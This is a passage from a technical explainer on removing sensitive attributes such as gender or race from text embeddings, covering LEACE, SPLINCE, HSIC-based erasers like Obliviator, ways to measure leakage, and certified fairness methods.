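No linear eraser makes a smaller change than LEACE. Let D = X − Z be the part that a linear eraser removes. Since Z must have no covariance with S, each coordinate of D must have the same covariance with S as that coordinate of X. It must also have that covariance with ŝ, because the regression's error is uncorrelated with every linear function of X, including D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a variable with a fixed covariance with ŝ has the least variance when it is a multiple of ŝ, and LEACE removes that multiple. The argument also works for any weighted combination of coordinates, so LEACE is optimal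 for every distance that comes from an inner product.

In the two-bit example, X = (s, t), where s and t are the ±1 versions of S and T. Their correlation is 0.6, so Cov(X,s) = (1, 0.6). The regression predicts s perfectly from the first coordinate, so ŝ = s, and LEACE outputs

Z = (s, t) − s(1, 0.6) = (0, t − 0.6s).

| S | T | Probability | Original embedding | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
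| 1 | 1 | 40% | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) |

The mean of the second coordinate is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0 in the group S = 1, and it is also zero in the other group. The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 1.53 for an orthogonal projection that deletes the same direction. The projection moves each point to the nearest point on the line perpendicular to the deleted direction, but an eraser can move the points onto a different line.

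A linear regression on Z explains 64% of the variance of t, compared with 100% before erasure. No linear eraser can keep more in this example. Zhao and colleagues derived the same 64% limit for squared error when the correlation is 0.6 and the embedding may retain no information about S.

### What linear erasure costs in practice

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset, where the target is the person's profession. When they kept the original profession classifier, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the root-mean-square gap between men's and women's true positive rates across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

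The gap can return because LEACE equalises the groups' average scores but not the decisions based on them. In the table above, a classifier that predicts T = 1 whenever the second coordinate is positive is always right, so it labels 80% of one group and 20% of the other positive. Guessing S from its decisions would be right 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because the error rate isn't a convex loss. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, note that a linear score can still rank people by S after LEACE, and that the group means are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the eraser.

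The size of the change to the embeddings matters a lot when nobody retrains the model that uses them. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while an eraser that deletes directions without adjusting for correlations between features raised it to 3.24. Deleting random directions had no measurable effect, so most of the increase under LEACE probably occurs because the model uses part-of-speech information.

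### Preserving the covariance with the target

LEACE doesn't use the target T, so it may weaken directions that help predict it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the smallest change for which

Cov(Z,S) = 0 and Cov(Z,T) = Cov(X,T).

This is possible if the eraser never has to delete and keep the same direction. In the two-bit example, Cov(X,t) = (0.6, 1), and SPLINCE outputs (0.94z, 1.56z), where z = t − 0.6s is the number that LEACE keeps. The mean squared change rises from 1.36 with LEACE to about 2.1 with SPLINCE.

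Although SPLINCE preserves the covariance exactly, it gives a retrained linear model no extra information. Both erasers keep only the number z, at different scales, and the model can adjust its weights to compensate. Holstege and colleagues prove the general result that if two projections delete the same directions, linear or logistic regression retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions from either one. The loss in predictive performance for such a model therefore depends only on which directions the eraser deletes.

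The choice between SPLINCE and LEACE can matter if the predictor stays frozen or its training penalises large weights. Holstege and colleagues tested penalised training on Bias in Bios by strengthening the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data, then testing on data without that correlation. SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE as the training correlation grew.

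The test of frozen predictors used Llama language models, which had to continue sentences about people in various professions with "he" or "she". The aim was to remove gender stereotypes, such as the assumption that plumbers are men, while keeping factual gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table shows how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he".

| Model | Eraser | Stereotype score | Factual score |
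|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 4.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in both models, but in Llama 2 it increased the effect to about 1.5 times its original size, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve a model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues say that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should do better and that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

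### How a nonlinear attacker recovers S

After LEACE, z is 0.4 or −1.6 for people with S = 1, and −0.4 or 1.6 for people with S = 0. An attacker can still recover S every time by computing z − z³, which is positive when S = 1 and negative when S = 0, so leakage is still the full bit. LEACE has removed no information in this example because it moved four distinct points to four other distinct points.

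Nonlinear attackers often succeed against real embeddings too, even though these are noisier. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the embedding, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

### A measure of nonlinear dependence

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends covariance to nonlinear patterns. It sums the squared covariances between many smooth functions of Z and many functions of S, with each set of functions orthonormal so that no pattern is counted twice. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero exactly when Z and S are independent.

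We don't have to list the functions. A kernel k(z, z′) measures how similar two embeddings are, for instance exp(−|z − z′|²/2), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. For n people, let K be the table of similarities between their embeddings, L the same for their values of S, and H the matrix that subtracts averages. The usual estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

When S divides people into two groups of equal size and L records whether two people belong to the same group, HSIC is a quarter of the difference between the average similarity within groups and the average similarity across groups. After LEACE in the two-bit example, these averages are 0.72 and 0.62, so HSIC is about 0.026 even though the covariance is zero.

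HSIC is easier to estimate than mutual information, but it isn't measured in bits, and it depends on the scale of the embeddings. If we shrink all the embeddings towards zero, every similarity approaches 1 and HSIC approaches zero, although the embeddings contain as much information as before. Methods that minimise HSIC therefore have to fix that scale.

### Trade-off curves without adversarial training

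Measures based on squared covariances also make it possible to compute a trade-off curve directly. Suppose we want a linear score z = w · X with a variance of 1 that maximises

Cov(z,T)² − λ Cov(z,S)².

Both terms are quadratic in w, so the best w is the leading eigenvector of a matrix we can estimate from the data. In the two-bit example, with both bits coded as ±1, the score for λ = 1 explains 90% of the variance of T and 10% of the variance of S. This pair is on the frontier that Zhao and colleagues derived for squared error. As λ grows, the score approaches the one that LEACE keeps.

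Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, solved the kernel version of this problem, in which the encoder can use nonlinear functions of the input. Their solution also gives the number of dimensions the embedding needs at each point on the trade-off curve. On an illustrative example and two real datasets, common adversarial methods didn't reach the curve. The curve is optimal only for this family of encoders and for dependence measures like HSIC, and could differ for others.

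A later paper by the same three researchers, *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024), distinguishes a trade-off curve set by the labels from one set by the data. The label curve describes an encoder that receives S and T themselves, as in the two-bit example, while the data curve describes one that receives only the actual input. The data curve can never be better, because an encoder with both labels could use them to generate an artificial input and encode it. It can be much worse. For instance, if the encoder in the two-bit example receives only T, it has to discard everything about T to hide S completely.

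### Obliviator

Some earlier nonlinear erasers map the embedding into a kernel's space of functions and apply a linear eraser there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that this stops only attackers that are linear in that space. Their method, Obliviator, instead minimises the HSIC between the finished embedding and S. This minimisation has no closed-form solution. Obliviator works in rounds of two steps.

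The first step trains a small neural network on the current embedding X′. Its loss is

HSIC(Z,S) − a HSIC(Z,X) − b HSIC(Z,X′) − c HSIC(Z,T),

where X is the original embedding and a, b and c are weights. The unsupervised version leaves out the last term because it has no labels for T. Even when those labels are available, the terms for X and X′ help, because HSIC adds many patterns into one number and the network may sacrifice the weak ones. A useful pattern that contributes little to HSIC(Z,T) may contribute more to HSIC(Z,X).

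The second step finds functions of the new Z that have zero covariance with S and the highest possible covariance with X, X′ and, if available, T, by solving another eigenvector problem. The values of the best functions become the next round's input, which makes the useful information easier for the network to extract. Rounds continue until attackers predict S hardly better than chance, and each round gives a point on a trade-off curve. Networks trained with the same loss in a single round never completed the erasure. Their accuracy in predicting both gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated.

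Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios, with 28 professions as T and gender as S, and on two sets of tweets. T was sentiment (happy or sad) in one set of tweets and whether the tweet mentions another user in the other. S was race in both, with dialect (African-American or Standard American English) as a proxy. They attacked every embedding with three neural networks and seven support vector machines and reported the best attacker's accuracy. The table shows how far above chance that accuracy remained after the best earlier method was applied to BERT embeddings. Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group.

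| Dataset | BERT fine-tuned for T, eraser may use T | Frozen BERT, eraser without T |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, mentions | 12 points | 12 points |
| Tweets, sentiment | 13 points | 9 points |
| Bias in Bios | 14 points | 8 points |

Obliviator reduced accuracy in predicting the sensitive attribute to near chance in all six cases. On the tweets, accuracy on the target fell very little when BERT had been fine-tuned and Obliviator could use target labels. It fell more when the embeddings were frozen and Obliviator had no target labels.

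Akbari and colleagues also erased gender from frozen Bias in Bios embeddings from three other language models. Erasure reduced accuracy in predicting profession about as much for GPT-2 as for BERT, and less for Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-7B. When erasure used profession labels, the DeepSeek embeddings lost only a little accuracy. They conclude that more capable models separate gender from profession better, so erasing gender reduces accuracy less. Four models and one dataset are weak evidence for a general trend, especially since the newer models' embeddings also have more coordinates (2,048 and 4,096, compared with 768).

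### A cheaper eraser for the same embeddings

A newer method suggests that Obliviator could have kept much of the useful information it discarded. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce Z and a decoder to rebuild X from Z and S. The loss is reconstruction error plus λ HSIC(Z,S), which resembles the 2018 loss of Moyer and colleagues with HSIC in place of the compression term.

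Reconstruction is also a better measure of what survives erasure than the HSIC between Z and X. At zero leakage, improving the reconstruction increases the information Z keeps about X. Simai and colleagues prove that HSIC has no such fixed relation to information, because two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC but different mutual information.

Their main theorem is that an embedding with perfect reconstruction and no leakage reaches the maximum of H(X|S) bits. They assume that X is a one-to-one function of S and another variable independent of S. For finite sets of embeddings, this is the case that *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats as the easiest, where the groups' distributions are permutations of each other. As with perfect erasure functions, the remaining information may not help predict T.

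Simai and colleagues compared their method with both versions of Obliviator on frozen Bias in Bios embeddings. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on profession. Always guessing "man" would predict gender correctly 53.7% of the time. They reported the best of five training runs for every method, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

| Embeddings | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Before erasure | Obliviator | Simai and colleagues |
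|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | not given | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

On BERT, the new method kept 13 points more accuracy than the supervised version of Obliviator, despite using no profession labels. On the tweets about mentions, it only matched that version. Obliviator also looks worse on DeepSeek in these results than in its own paper, since even 70% accuracy would be a loss of about 15 points.

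The erasure isn't quite complete. On the tweets, a statistical test never detected dependence between Z and race with 1,000 examples, but it did in at least half of the trials with 5,000. Removing the remaining dependence could reduce accuracy further.

### Does the cost lie in the data or the model?

Akbari and colleagues infer from the DeepSeek result that the loss in profession prediction after erasure reflects what a particular model has learned and is "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". This is clearly partly right, because all four models had the same biographies and labels, and therefore the same label curve. The association between gender and profession can't explain why erasure reduced profession prediction more on one model's embeddings than on another's.

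But the difference in lost target performance could come partly from how well the eraser handles each model's embeddings. With Simai and colleagues' method, BERT lost about 6.5 points and DeepSeek about 8.5 at similar levels of leakage, so the more capable model no longer had an advantage. Llama lost only about 2 points, but its embeddings still leaked more about gender, so that figure isn't comparable. I would therefore be wary of treating Obliviator's curve as a measurement of the model.

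The base-rate bound doesn't settle the question either, because it sets a minimum for total error, not for the error that erasure adds. When there are many professions to predict and predictions are independent of gender, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of professions. Before erasure, the BERT classifier was wrong about 20% of the time, so its error rates for the two groups already added up to roughly 0.4. The bound forces a loss of accuracy only if the distance is larger than this sum.

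Another experiment by Akbari and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. They used tweets with equal or unequal shares of the two dialects in each sentiment class and erased race, without using sentiment labels, until attackers could predict it with 55% accuracy. In the most unequal version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, the same association as in the two-bit example. The last column shows the highest accuracy that the base-rate bound allows under exact demographic parity, assuming equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and the same split in the test data.

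| Split | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after | Highest accuracy the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 90% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 80% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 70% |

The loss in accuracy rises with the association, as expected from the theory, but the bound explains almost none of it. In the first three rows, the classifier was already below the limit before erasure. In the last row, accuracy fell by 14.6 points, while exact parity would require a loss of only 2.4. Erasure left a parity gap of 0.067, which raises the limit to 73.4%, so even the 2.4-point loss wasn't strictly necessary. If the test tweets were balanced, the bound would be zero.

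Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss of accuracy to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence between the embedding and race. This explanation makes sense if the tweets the system will later process are balanced. If they are as skewed as the sample, the dependence is real and the eraser has to remove it. In that case, the embedding may mix sentiment and dialect so thoroughly that no eraser could do much better, or Obliviator may have discarded more than it needed to. A result from one eraser can't distinguish these two possibilities, because it shows only that a certain accuracy is achievable at a certain level of leakage. The measured loss is therefore an upper limit on the loss that erasure requires. For BERT embeddings of biographies, a better eraser lowered that limit from about 20 points to 6.5.

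## How can the remaining leakage be measured?

Measured leakage depends on the attacker used. For example, the attackers that Simai and colleagues tried predicted gender with only about 56% accuracy after erasure, but other attackers might do better. In the standard test, a researcher freezes the encoder, trains several kinds of new attackers on its embeddings, and reports how well the strongest one predicts the sensitive attribute S for people whose data was not used to train the encoder or the attacker.

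### Why the attackers must be new

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the discriminator's own score can understate the remaining leakage. They trained small recurrent networks to read tweets and predict either their sentiment or whether they mention another user, while a discriminator tried to predict the author's race (with dialect as a proxy), gender or age group. When the target was sentiment and S was race, the discriminator's accuracy fell to 49.0%, against a chance level of 50%. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. In the other three cases, the discriminator's final accuracy was also near 50%.

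| Target | Sensitive attribute | Attacker without adversarial training | Attacker after adversarial training | Target accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The training removed some information, but very little about gender and age. A likely reason the two networks differed is that the discriminator had to fit an encoder that kept changing, whereas the attacker trained on fixed embeddings.

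Measured leakage also depends on the test data. The attacker's accuracy at predicting race rose from 56.0% to 59.7% on tweets that were not used to train the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger discriminators, heavier penalties and several discriminators at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information.

More recent work has found the same problem with newer methods, and that testing with one kind of attacker isn't enough. Akbari and colleagues tested an encoder trained to erase the sensitive attribute in a single round. Their neural attackers predicted the attribute no better than chance, while a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. They then compressed the embeddings with the kernel functions that Obliviator uses between rounds, and the neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine. Compression can't add information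 about the sensitive attribute, so the neural attackers had failed because the original embeddings were hard to learn from.

Trying many attackers and reporting the best score slightly overstates leakage. With 1,000 test people and two equally common groups, an attacker that guesses at random has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The best of ten such attackers would score about 52.4% on average if their errors were independent. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attacker on one set of people and reporting its score on another.

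### What an attack proves

An attacker's cross-entropy can't be lower than H(S|Z), so H(S) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(S;Z). A successful attack therefore proves leakage, apart from sampling error, but a failed one doesn't rule it out. The cross-entropy must be measured on people outside the attacker's training set, since an attacker that memorises its training examples has almost no loss on them even if the embeddings are random.

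Many papers report only accuracy. Fano's inequality converts it into bits. If the attacker is wrong with probability e and S has m classes, then

H(S|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(m − 1).

To see why, suppose someone tells us whether the attacker's guess was right. This message carries at most h(e) bits. If the guess was right, we know S, and if it was wrong, m − 1 classes remain. If S is a fair bit and the attacker is 80% accurate, the leakage is at least 1 − h(0.2) = 0.278 bits.

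Fano's inequality gives a surprisingly small lower bound on leakage when there are many classes. In Klein and Nabi's best result on CelebA, the attacker identified people about 70 times as often as chance. If the identities are equally common, the bound is only 0.03 bits.

### Information that an attacker can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of attackers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. Let H_V(S|Z) be the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach with the embedding, and H_V(S) the lowest it can reach without it. The V-information is

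I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|Z).

The family V must include attackers that ignore Z, so that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible attacker, V-information equals I(S;Z). If V contains only linear classifiers, linear guardedness means zero V-information.

V-information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so processing an embedding can increase the information an attacker can use. After LEACE in the two-bit example, a linear attacker can't use the information about S in the remaining number z, but can recover the full bit from z − z³. The compression step in Akbari and colleagues' test likewise made unusable information usable to neural attackers.

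This also explains why an embedding can leak little to the discriminator it was trained against but more to most others. Xu and colleagues trained embeddings against one family of networks and attacked them with others, using the Adult and German credit datasets and a set of health records. The embeddings usually leaked least to the family used in training.

Estimating V-information from a sample is easier than estimating mutual information, because the family limits how complicated a pattern the attacker can fit. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The bound is loose in practice. If the attacker's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, one of the bound's two terms alone is 0.36 bits with 10,000 people and 95% confidence, which is large for an attribute that carries at most one bit.

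*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that an embedding can encode an attribute in a highly nonlinear form, so that it has high mutual information with the attribute but low V-information about it. Whether low V-information is good enough depends on the purpose. An employer who commits to a linear scoring rule can limit unfairness by limiting how much linear rules can use the sensitive attribute. For privacy, low V-information is a weak defence, since nobody can list all the attack models that a thief might build later.

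### What a sample can establish

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that the number of samples limits how high a reliable lower bound on mutual information can be. If a method uses N ≥ 50 samples and its estimate is a correct lower bound with 99% probability for every distribution, then the estimate is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with 96% probability, however large the true mutual information is.

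The proof uses the fact that mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. If a variable has an astronomical number of rare values, hardly any of them appears twice in a sample of N. If those values are replaced with a much smaller set of rare values, whose size is a constant times N², repeats are still unlikely and the samples look the same, but the entropy is now at most 2 ln N plus a constant. The method's lower bound must hold for this new distribution too, and since the samples don't distinguish the two distributions, the method can't give a higher bound for the original.

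With 10,000 samples the limit is about 34 bits. The limit hardly matters for a sensitive attribute with few classes, because I(S;Z) can't exceed H(S), which is only about 13 bits even for the CelebA identities. But I(X;Z), the information about the whole input, can run to hundreds of bits for a face embedding, so methods that measure utility by I(X;Z) can't guarantee its size from a realistic sample.

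For an attribute with few classes, the hard part is finding an upper bound on the leakage, and no method can supply one from samples alone when the embedding's values never repeat. Suppose that Z is continuous and independent of a fair bit S. Now suppose instead that each person's Z is drawn from a fixed list of ten billion values, originally picked at random from the same distribution, and that each value on the list has a fixed, randomly assigned value of S. S is then a function of Z, so the leakage is the full bit. But a sample of 10,000 people has only about a 0.5% chance of containing any value of Z twice, and without repeats it looks exactly like a sample from the original distribution, which leaks nothing. A guarantee of low leakage therefore needs an assumption about the data or a restriction on the encoder.

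### Choosing a yardstick

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it means little without the majority rate, as the 2019 results on Adult showed. Even when an embedding leaks, an optimal attacker may score no higher than the majority rate. Suppose two-thirds of the people are men, and the embedding carries a mark for 20% of the men and 38% of the women. Among people with the mark, 49% are women, so "man" is the best guess for everyone and accuracy stays at 66.7%. Yet a classifier that accepts only people without the mark has a parity gap of 18 points.

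Balanced accuracy and AUROC detect this leak because neither depends on the sizes of the groups. Both are 59% here, compared with 50% for an embedding that contains no information about the sensitive attribute. The leakage is 0.026 bits.

Bits are the natural unit for comparing an experiment with the theory, but the usual estimate of leakage, H(S) minus the attacker's cross-entropy, is too low when the attacker is overconfident. For example, an attacker that predicts a balanced binary attribute with 80% accuracy but always assigns 99.9% probability to its prediction has a cross-entropy of about 2 bits, so the estimate is about −1 bit. Fano's inequality shows from the same accuracy that the leakage is at least 0.278 bits. Recalibrating the attacker's probabilities on separate data usually fixes the problem.

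The parity gap describes one predictor, so it is a poor measure of what else the embedding contains. In Akbari and colleagues' tests on Bias in Bios, attackers recovered gender from the original BERT embeddings with 99.4% accuracy, but the parity gap of the profession classifier was only 0.020. They average the gap over 28 professions, and since most people don't belong to any given profession, this average cannot exceed 0.071. Erasure reduced the average gap from 0.020 to 0.015. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell much more, from 0.157 to 0.046. To limit every possible classifier, we need the largest parity gap any of them could have, which is twice the best attacker's balanced accuracy, minus 1.

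Some comparisons reduce a trade-off curve to the area under it, which can favour the wrong method. Suppose method A reaches 80% target accuracy when attacker accuracy is capped anywhere from 60% to 80%, but only 60% under a stricter cap. Method B reaches 74% under every cap. Over caps from 50% to 80%, B has the slightly larger area, with an average of 74% against 73.3%. But an organisation that can tolerate an attacker accuracy of 65% should choose A. Many erasers never bring the attacker close to chance, so the area also depends on how the researcher fills in the missing part of the curve.

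### Disclosures that an average hides

If S is binary and its two values are equally likely, an average leakage of 0.001 bits can come from revealing S for one person in 1,000 or from giving a very weak hint about everyone's S. The table compares the two cases.

| | Weak hint about everyone | S itself for one person in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage I(S;Z) | 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |
| Best attacker's accuracy | 51.9% | 50.05% |
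| AUROC | 0.519 | 0.501 |
| Largest parity gap | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Maximal leakage | 0.053 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| Attacker's highest certainty | 51.9% | 100% |

Only the second embedding exposes anyone, yet it looks safer on accuracy, AUROC and the parity gap. A test set of 1,000 people also has a 37% chance of including none of the exposed people.

Maximal leakage, which Issa and colleagues introduced, covers a different kind of worst case. It considers an attacker who wants to guess some unknown function of S, and asks by what factor seeing Z can multiply the chance of guessing correctly. The logarithm of the largest such factor is

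log₂ Σ_z max_s p(z|s).

If the classes of S are equally common, maximal leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the best attacker's accuracy to chance. Klein and Nabi's attacker did about 70 times better than chance, so the maximal leakage of their embedding is at least 6.2 bits, whereas Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.03 bits of mutual information. Maximal leakage is thus much more sensitive to a large relative gain in accuracy when guesses are rarely right. But it still averages the attacker's success over the encoder's outputs, so it doesn't detect the one exposed person in the table.

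A point-wise limit does catch that person, because it restricts how far p(s|z) may differ from p(s) for each output z separately. *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) allows a different limit for each output. Its example is a medical report that reads "healthy", "low risk", "high risk" or "critical", where the last two need stricter limits because they are more sensitive.

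They measure utility by I(X;Z). They show that when the limits are small and the matrix of probabilities p(s|x) is invertible, the best encoder needs only two outputs, the ones with the loosest limits ε₁ and ε₂, and utility is proportional to ε₁ε₂. In the two-bit example, suppose the encoder sees only T and each output may leave an attacker at most 60% certain of S. The encoder then keeps 0.08 bits about T. If the limit for one output drops to 51%, it keeps only 0.008 bits. The attacker's beliefs must average to the base rate of S, so the encoder can send the output with the looser limit only once for every ten times it sends the other.

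The result also implies that, in the medical example, the best encoder never sends "high risk" or "critical" if they have the strictest limits. This encoder is optimal for mutual information, which doesn't account for the fact that a doctor needs these reports most. The invertibility condition is also restrictive because it requires exactly as many inputs as sensitive classes. For larger numbers of inputs, Zamani and colleagues approximate the problem with a linear program.

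Attackers can also differ in what they already know. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the release of a statistic computed from many people's records. It looks for the record and prior beliefs that give the most leakage, among all attackers with at least b bits of uncertainty about the whole dataset. This addresses the weakness of I(S;Z) against attackers with side information, though the leakage about each record is still an average over outputs. The paper's algorithm is guaranteed to converge only locally, so it may miss the worst attacker and underestimate the leakage.

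### Certificates against every attacker

A certificate is an upper limit that holds for every classifier or attacker that uses Z, with a stated probability of error. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) obtains one by restricting the encoder to a decision tree, which sorts people into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same embedding. Because values of Z repeat, one can count the members of each group in each cell.

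The best attacker guesses, in each cell, the group that is more likely to produce that cell. Its balanced accuracy is

½ Σᵢ max(p(zᵢ|S = 0), p(zᵢ|S = 1)).

Jovanović and colleagues calculate an upper limit for this sum from confidence intervals for the overall group sizes, each group's share in every cell, and the average over cells. Doubling the limit and subtracting 1 gives the certified parity gap, which is correct with 95% probability. The certificate requires independent samples from the same population as the people the system will later process, and the data used for the cell intervals must not have been used to build the tree. It requires no assumptions about the attacker or the shape of the data.

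One drawback of FARE is lower accuracy. On income and health data, its best accuracy was up to 1.5 points below that of an unprotected classifier. The loss could be larger on new tasks. With the measured parity gap limited to 20 points, FARE's accuracy on five health targets not used in training was 0.5 to 5.6 points below that of the best uncertified method.

The certificates are also loose. One classifier had a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same embeddings, half of them deliberately unfair, and all had gaps below the limit. But an attacker could still reach almost 70% balanced accuracy within that limit. On the five new targets, embeddings with measured gaps of at most 20 points had certified limits of 48 to 73 points.

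Some of this looseness comes from sample size. Suppose 10,000 people are spread evenly across the cells, and each cell holds equal numbers from two groups. Uncertainty about the group shares alone produces a certified gap of about 9 points with 10 cells and 35 points with 100. More cells let the embedding carry more information about the target, but they leave fewer people in each cell, which loosens the certificate.

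*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FRG, a method that lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap and the probability of exceeding it. FRG trains an ordinary neural encoder, then trains a separate attacker and measures the attacker's parity gap on data that neither network has seen. If the upper end of a confidence interval for this gap is below the user's limit, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns no solution. It doesn't try a second encoder on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

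On Adult, Californian income data and health records, FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs, the rate the user had requested, and found a solution in at least 90%. Several older methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE also met the limits, but the gaps it certified were often several times larger than the user wanted. Luo and colleagues ran each setting only 20 times, which is too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%. A method with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of 14%.

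FRG's guarantee is weaker than FARE's because it assumes that the network it trains as an attacker is the best possible attacker. Akbari and colleagues' networks scored at chance on embeddings from which a support vector machine recovered the sensitive attribute about 80% of the time. A test that relied on those networks could have approved the embeddings. FRG usefully adds a confidence interval to the standard attack, but it doesn't protect against attackers stronger than the one it trains.

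### What a fair comparison must report

Two methods are comparable only if the same people attack both, with the same effort. A paper that compares them should report:

- leakage at equal utility, or both full trade-off curves, since a single pair of numbers for each method often leaves the winner undecided;
- the kinds of attacker, their settings and the number of people they trained on, including at least one attacker unlike the discriminator;
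- the same attackers' results on the original embeddings, which show whether they can find S when it is certainly there;
- how the data were split, and whether any person appears both in training and in the test;
- the majority rate of S, its number of classes and the base rate of T in each group;
- leakage in bits from a calibrated attacker, together with balanced accuracy or AUROC;
- how often the attacker was both very certain and right, because averages hide these cases;
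- the spread over random seeds, with the failed runs included;
- for a certificate, its probability of error and whether it assumes a particular attacker.

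## Can an embedding reveal the target attribute and nothing more?

An attacker who predicts the sensitive attribute S from an embedding may be using only what the embedding reveals about the target T. In the two-bit example, where S and T agree 80% of the time, anyone who knows T can guess S with 80% accuracy without seeing an embedding. Statisticians call this imputation. Conditional leakage, I(S;Z|T), is the information about S that the embedding Z adds for someone who already knows T. An embedding that reveals nothing about S beyond what T does has zero conditional leakage, although its ordinary leakage, I(S;Z), may be well above zero.

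Imputation isn't always harmless. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) studied attacks that use a trained model to infer a missing attribute of people in its training data. The earlier attacks it tested revealed nothing that imputation couldn't. But imputation requires knowing how the attributes are related in the population, and an attacker can learn that from a model. In one test, attackers tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. When they had 5,000 records to learn from, 62% of the 100 patients that imputation ranked highest were Hispanic, compared with 64% for an attack that inspected the model's neurons. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%.

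### Less leakage can mean more conditional leakage

When S and T agree, the best encoder for the two-bit example sends T with probability r and a blank otherwise. Lowering r reduces leakage but increases conditional leakage.

| r | I(S;Z) | I(S;Z given T) | Bits about S from Z and T together | People whose S is certain to someone with Z and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 | 0% |
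| 0.75 | 0.151 | 0.073 | 0.351 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.171 | 0.449 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.322 | 0.600 | 60% |

The encoder sends a blank only when S and T agree, so a blank reveals S to anyone who knows T. In the last row, the embedding alone reveals nothing about S, but the embedding and T together reveal more than twice as much about S as T alone. An attacker's accuracy would not show this, because guessing that S equals T is the best strategy in every row. Accuracy stays at 80% even as the attacker becomes certain of S for more people.

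This encoder hides S by making Z harder to interpret without knowing S. Z carries 0.722 bits about T for someone who knows S, but only 0.4 bits for someone who doesn't. When I(S;Z) is zero, the difference, here 0.322 bits, equals the conditional leakage.

### Why the two goals conflict

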